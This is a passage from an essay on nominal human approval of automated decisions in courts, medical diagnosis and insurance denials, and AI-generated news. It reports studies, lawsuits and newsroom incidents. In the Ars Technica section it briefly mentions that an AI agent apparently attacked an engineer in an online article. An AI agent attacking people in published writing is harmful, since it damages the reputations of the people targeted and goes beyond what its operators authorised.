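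Cost has the same effect on small claims. If a landlord wrongly keeps a deposit of 400 euros, no sensible tenant will pay a lawyer 1,000 euros to recover it. For her, the alternative to a program that gets nine out of ten such disputes right is no decision at all. The outcome would also not depend on which judge she happened to get, and people seem to mind an AI judge less if they get a hearing. If both sides freely choose the program, it is not obvious who else is entitled to object.

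Some courts have already automated part of this work, though less than headlines suggest. Estonia's justice ministry, for example, later corrected 2019 reports that the country was building a "robot judge" for small claims. Germany has a much older system for payment orders. A creditor can apply for one, and a court computer issues it under the court's seal without a judge's signature. The computer doesn't examine whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object, in which case the dispute can go to an ordinary court. Otherwise, the creditor can obtain an order that lets bailiffs collect, and the debtor then has one more chance to object.

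This is compatible with the second premise, because there is no dispute to judge until someone objects. But it depends on people opening their post. Debtors who are ill, frightened or bad at German lose by default, much like the Michigan workers who never saw their questionnaires. In England, the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 goes further. It allows people accused of certain minor offences to plead guilty online and receive an automatic conviction and a standard fine, with no magistrate involved. The accused must choose this route, and none of the offences carries a prison sentence.

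Private arbitration relies more on consent for its legitimacy, because the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The software analyses the claims and drafts the award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can change it, and signs. Despite its name, this is a recommender system, and the value of the human review depends on how much time the arbitrator spends on the file.

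Two building firms with lawyers can reasonably accept that arrangement, or even one with no human at all, because they know what they are giving up and could have gone elsewhere. Consent is much weaker when the clause is in paragraph 38 of a phone contract, and nobody consents to a criminal charge. Someone who agrees to a human arbitrator also hasn't agreed to let a machine write the decision. John LaPaglia, who lost an arbitration against the games company Valve, asked a federal court in 2025 to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it.

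The automated procedures that are easiest to defend therefore let a person who objects get a hearing before a judge before the loss becomes final. A legislature could extend them to many more small claims if it kept this right to a judge. It would have to pay for enough judges to hear the objections, and a government that automates its courts to save money may be tempted to fund too few.

### What the law forbids

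European law restricts the use of AI in courts more than American law does. The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if courts use them to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. It treats similar tools in arbitration and mediation the same way, but not software for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments. High-risk systems are allowed, subject to testing and documentation requirements and the postponed rules on human oversight. The closest the Act comes to a ban is a statement in its preamble that final decision-making must remain human, but the preamble guides interpretation and creates no separate prohibition.

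Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to assess a person's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" limits this ban, as it does the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, so a tool that also uses facts linked to actual criminal conduct may be lawful.

France's rule is older and leaves that word out. Since 1978, its data protection law has said that no court decision involving an assessment of someone's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. A French judge who listed a COMPAS score among her reasons for sentencing Loomis would have trouble defending the decision, even if she also cited plenty of independent factors. But the rule covers only the profiling of people, so it does not stop a judge from asking a language model to draft her analysis of a contract, or of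 the word "unreasonable".

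## Doctors who sign what a system proposes

Doctors can be sued for signing a wrong diagnosis, whereas most countries protect judges from lawsuits over wrong rulings. Medicine therefore shows what happens when the person who approves a machine's proposal can lose money and a career if it is wrong.

### What the doctor answers for

Suppose a radiologist reports that a cluster of pale specks on a woman's mammogram is harmless, and fourteen months later a surgeon removes a tumour from the same spot. If the woman sues the radiologist for malpractice in an American court, she has to prove that he fell below the *standard of care*, roughly what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done with the same image, and that this harmed her. If most competent radiologists would also have called the specks harmless, she will probably lose, even if she shows that he missed a cancer.

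The state medical board, which grants the radiologist's licence, can punish nominal approval even when no patient is injured, whereas a malpractice suit requires an injury. A radiologist who signed two hundred reports without opening the images could lose his licence even if all two hundred women were healthy. But boards depend heavily on complaints, and a healthy woman with a clean report has no reason to make one.

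Using software doesn't remove either duty. The computer's benign rating may explain the radiologist's mistake, but a court will still ask whether a competent colleague would have accepted it. That standard also changes with common practice, so once most radiologists use a tool, a doctor who refuses to use it may have to justify the refusal.

### Two kinds of medical software

In medicine, recommender systems are called *assistive* AI. They give a doctor information or propose an answer, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. Fully automated systems are called *autonomous* AI, and they make the diagnosis or treatment decision without a doctor reviewing the case first. The same program can be either, depending on whether the clinic sends its output to a doctor or straight to the patient.

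American law gives software makers a reason to keep a doctor involved. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, though not software that analyses images such as mammograms. To qualify, the software must advise a healthcare professional. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for the advice and not rely primarily on it. A program that suggests a lower dose could qualify if it displays the kidney test and the guideline behind the suggestion, but probably not if it displays only "reduce dose".

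The FDA's current reading of the rule, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Urgency now counts against the claim that a doctor can review the advice independently, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time-critical". The National Law Review notes that the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

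This is a sensible test of software, but it only covers what the software *allows* a doctor to do. A program can pass even if no doctor who uses it ever looks at the reasons.

### When the advice is wrong

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which doctors had everything they needed to check the machine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had really made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

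| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's advice was wrong, even the most experienced group of doctors read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly, although reading mammograms was their job and they had the images in front of them.

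The experiment compares images that had good suggestions with images that had bad ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists, without help, would have rated the twelve that had bad ones. No patient was at risk, and the error rate (30 per cent of the last 40 images) was higher than a working product's, though radiologists might check a more reliable tool even less.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include the unaided comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked a false finding, inexperienced readers gave the correct "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 either way. Nine readers are too few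 to show that experts are immune to this bias, and Dratsch's experts clearly weren't. Both studies do suggest that doctors still learning to read scans on their own are the worst at checking a machine's findings.

Language models give doctors a fluent argument as well as a rating. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues described a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with some training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged about 85 per cent.

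Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases and doctors without it scored 74. The model alone scored about 92. Newer models would presumably do better, which makes it harder to justify requiring a doctor's signature on the grounds that doctors catch errors.

### Losing the ability to disagree

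A doctor who has stopped practising a skill can't use it to check anything. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres still did some colonoscopies without it, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

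The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Taken at face value, the drop means that about six more patients in every hundred went home with an undetected adenoma.

The design can't establish that the software caused this, because patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT-Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the field, advises caution in interpreting the result.

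If the drop is real, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse. Either explanation would support the fifth premise, that automation leaves professionals judging less, but one before-and-after study is weak evidence.

### Fewer readings in Sweden

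The best evidence on the other side comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. For half of the women, software scored the images first. It sent most images to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two, and it marked suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that the radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was meaningfully worse, and found that it was not. The 12 per cent difference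 in the software's favour might be chance. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, and false alarms did not increase.

This is consistent with Dratsch. The Swedish radiologists may have relied on the software just as heavily, but it was good enough, and two radiologists still read the riskiest images. Results also count for more here than they did with the father's housing benefit, because a missed cancer eventually becomes apparent.

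In the MASAI trial, AI assisted radiologists, and a radiologist still read every image. The results support removing the second reader for most women but do not show what would happen without the first. A woman whose cancer was missed can still ask a named doctor why he cleared her image, and he might have to admit that he looked less carefully because the software had rated it low-risk.

### Jurors and the doctor who disagreed

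That radiologist could at least cite the software's output in his defense. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested what happens to one who can't. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors, and each read about a radiologist whose patient was suing him for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

When the story mentioned no AI, 56 per cent of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case. If the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. But if the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, the figure rose to 73 per cent. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made some of them more lenient.

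A radiologist may overrule the software a hundred times and spare ninety-nine women a needless biopsy, but if the hundredth has cancer and sues, jurors will see only her case. He can protect himself by agreeing whenever the software flags something, but other patients then undergo needless biopsies and worry. A doctor's right to overrule the software is worth less if exercising that right makes him easier to sue. Albright's Kentucky judges had a similar incentive to follow advice, since a recommendation of leniency reduced the blame for being lenient.

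An earlier experiment, by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in 2021, tested how people judge doctors' treatment decisions. Participants considered doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care less liable than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting it in favour of standard care did not similarly reduce a doctor's perceived liability. The participants only read short scenarios online, whereas a real jury hears experts and argues for hours. Still, lawyers settle most malpractice claims by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' first reactions may matter even in cases that never reach trial.

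### Letting the maker pay

Some autonomous systems are used in clinics where nobody could check the result. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so patients need regular eye examinations, but many skip them. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage from photographs taken in an ordinary doctor's surgery. The software recommends that the patient either see an eye specialist or return in a year, and no specialist looks at the photographs first.

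In the trial behind that authorisation, the software correctly identified about 87 per cent of the patients who had the disease and about 91 per cent of those who didn't. At that rate, about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease would be told to come back in a year. The family doctor can't catch those errors because she isn't trained to read retinal images. Making her liable would turn her into a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

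Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, argues that the makers of autonomous AI should be liable for its mistakes, and his company took out malpractice insurance to cover them. The American Medical Association has taken a similar position. The clinic remains responsible for its own work, such as photographing the eye properly and making sure a patient with a positive result gets an appointment. Abràmoff also has a commercial reason for his view, since few family doctors would buy a device that could get them sued over a disease they can't diagnose. Still, the maker knows the most about the software's errors and is the only party that can correct them for every patient.

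The company would pay a patient whose disease the software missed, but it might not be able to tell her why the software passed her photograph. It could explain how it tested the software and why it accepted that many misses. An eye specialist could also look at the photograph and say whether the damage was visible. A maker's liability is easiest to accept in cases like this, where the software does one narrow task and other people can check its errors.

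### Utah's automatic refills

Since around the start of 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot from the company Doctronic to renew medicines that a doctor has already prescribed. The chatbot checks the prescription in a pharmacy database, asks about the patient's health, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah waived its rules under a 12-month agreement.

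The safeguards are fairly extensive. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software may act alone in that class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that someone then checks a random sample of about 10 per cent. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

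Doctors who review 250 renewals are more likely to catch common mistakes than rare ones. If they find no serious errors, the statisticians' "rule of three" (three divided by the number of cases) gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 1.2 per cent, so the true rate could still be as high as 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. Doctronic also reports that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 cases, but the company did that review itself, and the cases were urgent care rather than renewals.

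In July, AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill, although some early headlines had described a system without doctors. Doctronic's software was then a recommender system, but it had permission to become fully automated, and the company expected to make that change soon.

Suppose a woman has taken the same blood pressure tablets for six years and has recently developed a dry cough, which some of these tablets can cause. If the chatbot asks about side effects, she may say she has none, because she thinks she has a cold. A doctor on the telephone might hear her cough and ask about it, but her own doctor's office might also have renewed the tablets without speaking to her. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of requiring access to patients' full medical records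 against how little information doctors routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

The pilot's weakest point is its oversight. AP reports that the five-member oversight board is made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors, and that the head of the medical licensing board learned about the programme from the news. In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied to their concerns, and the pilot continued. A Utah doctor's peers can question her and restrict her licence if she renews the wrong medicine, but they have no such power over software that does the same work.

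Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The state can cancel the agreement, much as it can revoke a doctor's licence. But insurance covers only financial liability, and even that is uncertain. The health law professor Michelle Mello points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind such an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

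### A predicted stay of 16.6 days

In June 2019, 85-year-old Frances Walter was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder. A program called nH Predict compared her with patients in a database of six million and estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. Ross and Herman (2023) report in *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' collection of their work for the health news site STAT, that her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day.

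Medical notes from that month show that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. Yet two days before the denial, a medical director at naviHealth, the company that made the program, had asserted that she no longer qualified for care, citing the 16.6 days. She had used up her life savings by the time a federal judge, more than a year later, called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

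UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Walter had a different insurer, but the process was similar for patients on UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of public health insurance for older people. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's details, and the program estimates the length of stay. When a review is due, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a physician, called a medical director, who can deny the extra days.

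In a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, UnitedHealth Group says that coordinators may approve care but never deny it. According to the company, only physicians deny care, after examining the individual case against Medicare's criteria and "without relying on nH Predict". The company says the program helps families prepare for the patient's discharge and helps coordinators decide when to schedule a review. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, who receive eight to twelve weeks of training.

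This arrangement is careful on paper, since anyone can approve care but only a doctor can deny it. But former employees told Ross and Herman that the people below the doctor were under pressure. According to internal documents, coordinators had a target of keeping patients' total stays within 3 per cent of the program's prediction in 2022, and within 1 per cent in 2023. If the program predicts a combined 100 days for ten patients, the 1 per cent target allows 101. If one patient then needs nine extra days, the other nine must leave a combined eight days early.

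Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a coordinator, said the company fired her for missing targets, including this one. UnitedHealth replied that the target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients. It also denied giving staff incentives to use the tool to deny care.

The doctor at the end of the process might not have corrected for any of this. After staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A manager told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document. If the supervisor was right, that doctor denied care by approving, in name only, a date the program had set.

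The two accounts are closer than they seem. A physician may have signed every denial, as UnitedHealth says, and the program may still have determined when a denial was considered, what the coordinator dared to recommend and what the physician expected to find.

A court may have to find out how much the physicians decided for themselves. Families of UnitedHealth patients sued in November 2023, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company denies coverage because it knows nobody will hold it accountable for wrongful denials. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case now depends on whether they did.

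The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. The order also notes a Senate finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. The increase could reflect the program, the targets, or a deliberate policy of paying for less. The court hasn't yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of everyone affected or whether their claims are valid.

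The 90 per cent error rate often quoted for nH Predict is misleading. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be much lower than 90 per cent. But appeals are a poor way to hold doctors accountable for their denials when only two patients in a thousand file one.

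### Laws that require a doctor to refuse

Medicare's regulators responded to such practices before the courts did. Since 2024, an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Any AI tool the insurer uses in the process must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data.

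Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, comes closest to writing the fourth premise into law. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. But state laws like these generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, so neither would have helped Frances Walter.

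Rules that require a physician to decide also forbid something that UnitedHealth says it never did. If a physician already signs every denial, such a rule changes nothing unless somebody checks how the physician decides. The insurer Cigna faces a lawsuit over a system that, according to the complaint, let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Each of those denials had a doctor's name on it. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported on 30 October 2026 that the patients had asked a California court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

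A June 2026 comment in *The Lancet* described the human in the loop as often "symbolic reassurance rather than substantive protection", as Knight puts it in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by a company that sells software to insurers. The description fits a doctor who denies a claim every second, but it fits the Swedish radiologists poorly, since they read fewer images and the women they screened did at least as well.

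Arizona's regulators could find out which description fits an insurer by asking for records it probably already has, such as how long each medical director had a file open before denying the claim and how often she disagreed with the coordinator. They could also ask whether anyone's bonus or job depended on the predicted date. An insurer could still have its doctors keep files open longer without reviewing them more carefully, so the regulators would need to pick some denials at random and ask the doctor who signed each one to explain it.

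## Journalists and editors who answer for what is published

An insurance regulator can pick a denial at random and ask the doctor who signed it to explain it, but in most democracies no official can question a newspaper editor about a story in this way. Journalists usually don't need a licence, so a reporter fired for inventing a source can immediately start publishing on his own website.

That freedom matters because a government that licensed reporters could silence the ones whose questions embarrassed its officials. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws helped to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Ross and Herman found out about the 1 per cent target at naviHealth. None of them could order a payment or overturn a denial, but their reporting gave members of parliament and judges more information to use when they questioned the people in charge.

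The press can hold a government to account only while people believe what they read. Hartzog and Silbey count the free press among the institutions that AI endangers, and AI could plausibly damage it by making it less credible. A minister can dismiss a damaging report more easily if the same newspaper printed an invented quotation the month before.

### What takes the place of a licence

In 1863 Joseph Hooker, a Union general in the American Civil War, ordered the newspaper correspondents with his army to sign their reports so that he could hold them responsible for what they wrote. Today it is mostly readers who use bylines to see whom to blame. Accountability doesn't require bylines, however. *The Economist* prints almost none, and its editor answers for the articles instead.

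Some countries write the editor's role into law. A Swedish newspaper must have a "responsible editor" with the power to decide everything it prints. If an article is defamatory, she alone is liable, and the law treats her as having known about it and agreed to it even if she never read it. Her position resembles a moral crumple zone, but unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she can stop any article. She can't read three hundred of them a day, so in practice she answers for the people she hired and the checks she set up, and much less for her own judgement of a particular story.

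Defamation law lets an injured person demand an answer in court, but in the United States an editor's nominal approval may make the claim harder to win. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness means having serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to check is not enough. An editor who never read a machine-written story had no doubts, so her inattention might protect her. A court could still find it reckless to publish unread text from software that she knew invented things. In England, by contrast, a publisher who relies on the public interest defence must show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, which is hard to do if nobody there had read the story.

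Suppose a newspaper publishes a software-generated story describing the father as a benefit cheat. To win a libel case, he would usually have to show only that the paper was careless, because he is a private person. But his family can't pay its rent and couldn't afford a libel lawyer, so he is more likely to ask for a correction. If the paper refuses, he can complain to a press council, such as Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which can require its member newspapers to print a correction but can't make them pay him.

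### Writing, publishing and choosing who sees it

In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* correctly reported that United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On a Sunday in September 2008 the old story appeared, without its original date, in a list of popular articles on the website of a sister newspaper in Florida. Google News's software picked it up and treated it as new. The next morning an employee of a research firm found it through Google and sent a summary to users of Bloomberg's financial terminals. United's shares fell from about $12 to $3 before the exchange halted trading, although the airline had left bankruptcy two years earlier.

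A person had written that article, and it had been true. The trouble started when software selected it to show to people. An editor can use a machine to write a story, publish it, or select who sees it. A reporter who asks a chatbot for a first draft has automated some of the writing but none of the publishing. A newspaper that bans AI from its newsroom still depends on other companies' software to reach most of its readers.

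The choice of who sees a story has been fully automated the longest. Google News opened in 2002 with a notice on its front page that computers had chosen the stories without human editors. Facebook and YouTube rank posts separately for each user, billions of times a day, and no staff could review each ranking. Having people review an algorithm's choices doesn't always help. In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the contractors who edited its list of "Trending" topics, and within days the list featured a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Facebook explained that the topic had passed its initial review because enough articles mentioned it, so the review had not included checking whether the story was true.

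The EU's Digital Services Act lets people object to some of these decisions. A platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must tell the user why, and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain. Article 20 requires the platform to decide that complaint "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. Software may therefore make the first decision alone, but a person must be involved if the user objects, much as with Germany's automated payment orders.

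The rule requires less of the human supervisor than it seems to. "Supervision" could mean just watching software reject complaints, and the word "solely" leaves room for nominal human approval, as it does in the GDPR. A user who loses a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions don't bind the platform.

Ordinary ranking mostly falls outside the complaints rule. If the software shows an investigation of the benefits office to 400 people when it could have shown it to 40,000, the platform has not restricted anything, so the newspaper has no decision to contest. The platform only has to publish the main factors its ranking uses. This limit seems reasonable, since no reporter has a right to an audience, but it means nobody answers for how many people see a particular story.

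Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has generally required the largest platforms to give news organisations reasons, and 24 hours to reply, before suspending their content or making it less visible for breaking the platform's terms. To qualify for this protection, an outlet must declare, among other things, that it doesn't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

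### A label or an editor

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires anyone who publishes in a professional capacity to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has both gone through human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or company. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the Act's Article 14 on human oversight but did not postpone this duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the date of publication counts for text, so an article generated in July and published in August needs a label unless it qualifies for the exemption.

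The law therefore gives publishers an incentive to have someone answer for what they publish, but doesn't require it. A publisher that would rather not pay an editor can add the label instead.

In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines human review more strictly than most laws on automated decisions do. People with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the text's substance and at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority in practice. A spelling check does not count, and neither does having an editorial policy, asking a second AI to review the first, or approving a text without engaging with it.

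The exemption also lapses if AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it. Suppose an editor approves a 600-word report on a town council's decision, and the newspaper's software then cuts it to 80 words for the home page. Unless somebody checks the short version too, it needs a label. The rule is sensible because the cut may remove the one sentence that made the report fair.

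Editorial responsibility has to rest with a legal or natural person, which can be a company, and the guidelines tell publishers to make the contact details easy to find. The father would know where to send his complaint about the "benefit cheat" story, but he might not know who decided to run it.

A voluntary code of practice accompanies the law. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media organisations already covered by European media law may rely on their existing editorial procedures, while other signatories must adopt a review policy and make sure someone holds editorial responsibility. But the code does not call for documenting the review of individual texts. A regulator who suspected an editor of approving articles without reading them would therefore need other evidence, such as how long each article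 was open on the editor's screen. By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the part on labelling, including the Lithuanian news sites Delfi and 15min (European Commission, 2026).

Some journalists thought even this went too far. Nyrud and Carlén (2026), lawyers for the Norwegian and Swedish journalists' unions, argued in February that the law should presume editorial control wherever certain news outlets already carry legal responsibility. The EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, made a related point in June when it asked the Commission to take account of broadcasters' strict standards and human editorial responsibility. Their worry is reasonable, because an authority that investigates how carefully an editor read a story comes close to supervising the press. But legal responsibility only settles who is liable if the story is wrong, and doesn't show that anyone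 read it.

The business news site Quartz shows how hard the line may be to draw. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) reported on 9 October that a single reporter, apparently making heavy use of AI, was writing more than fifty of the site's stories a day. Over eight hours, that leaves less than ten minutes for each story, about as long as the benefits officer had for each of her two hundred files. Ten minutes may be enough to check a company's press release against its accounts, but not to telephone someone who disputes what the company says. Little evidence exists yet on how European newsrooms apply the new test. The first report from a study of this, the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), was due in November.

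### Who answered when it went wrong

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. One of the ten was *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel attributed to Isabel Allende. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had asked an AI tool for the list and hadn't checked it. King Features, a Hearst company, sold the supplement to the *Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, and nobody on the *Sun-Times* staff reviewed it before it went to print.

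Buscaglia immediately accepted full blame, and King Features stopped working with him. But Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the paper's owner, wrote to readers that AI had not distributed or printed the stories, and that people had made choices at every step. She explained how everyone had missed the problem with the supplement, and said subscribers would not pay for that edition. In Bovens's terms, this was a fairly full account of the process, given to a forum of readers who could cancel their subscriptions. The case also counts against the unions' proposal, because a newspaper with legal responsibility and editorial standards had published something that none of its editors had read.

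Politico's journalists used arbitration to hold the company to account for two AI products. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other wrote policy reports for paying subscribers. The staff's contract required 60 days' notice of certain new AI tools and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. According to the winning side's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that nobody had edited either product's output, that the reports contained "glaring errors", and that the company had left mistakes in the summaries uncorrected. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that managers told staff they respected the decision but had to "adapt quickly". The company later agreed to shut down the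 report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

Much like a doctor's licence, the contract gave these journalists an externally enforceable basis for objecting to their employer's plans. The protection is narrower, though, because it belongs to the staff. They could bargain it away for higher pay, and a reader misled by a summary could not have gone to arbitration.

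Reporters took most of the blame in two cases from 2026. In February the technology site Ars Technica published invented quotations from Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in an online article. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the Ars Technica article, had been working in bed with a fever. When an AI tool for extracting quotations failed, he turned to ChatGPT and ended up with paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. The editor-in-chief apologised, Edwards accepted full responsibility and said his co-author was not to blame, and the company dismissed him.

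Two months later the *Liberty Times*, one of Taiwan's largest newspapers, reported an angry confrontation between two Taipei politicians that never took place. The reporter, Karen Tshuà, was covering two campaign events at once. She had used an AI tool to transcribe a colleague's recordings and had not listened to them before filing. According to Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI*, the newspaper expressed regret and noted that Tshuà had apologised, but did not mention AI. Readers had to learn what had happened from her Facebook page.

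Neither reporter was quite a moral crumple zone, since each could have checked the original words. But both worked in poor conditions, and no editor caught the fabrication in either story before publication. The editor at Ars Technica at least said publicly what had gone wrong, while nobody at the *Liberty Times* with the power to change how the paper uses AI gave any explanation.

Sometimes the name on a story belongs to someone who had nothing to do with it. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, reports that Cleveland.com published an article under the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a Cleveland reporter, while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The site later credited the story to a desk that uses AI and said that someone had added her name in error. Unlike a doctor who signs a denial without reading it, Durbin did not put her own name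 to the article. Another publisher, Brown Brothers Media, admitted that until May 2026 it had used bylines that belonged to no real person, so a reader with a complaint would have had no author to contact.

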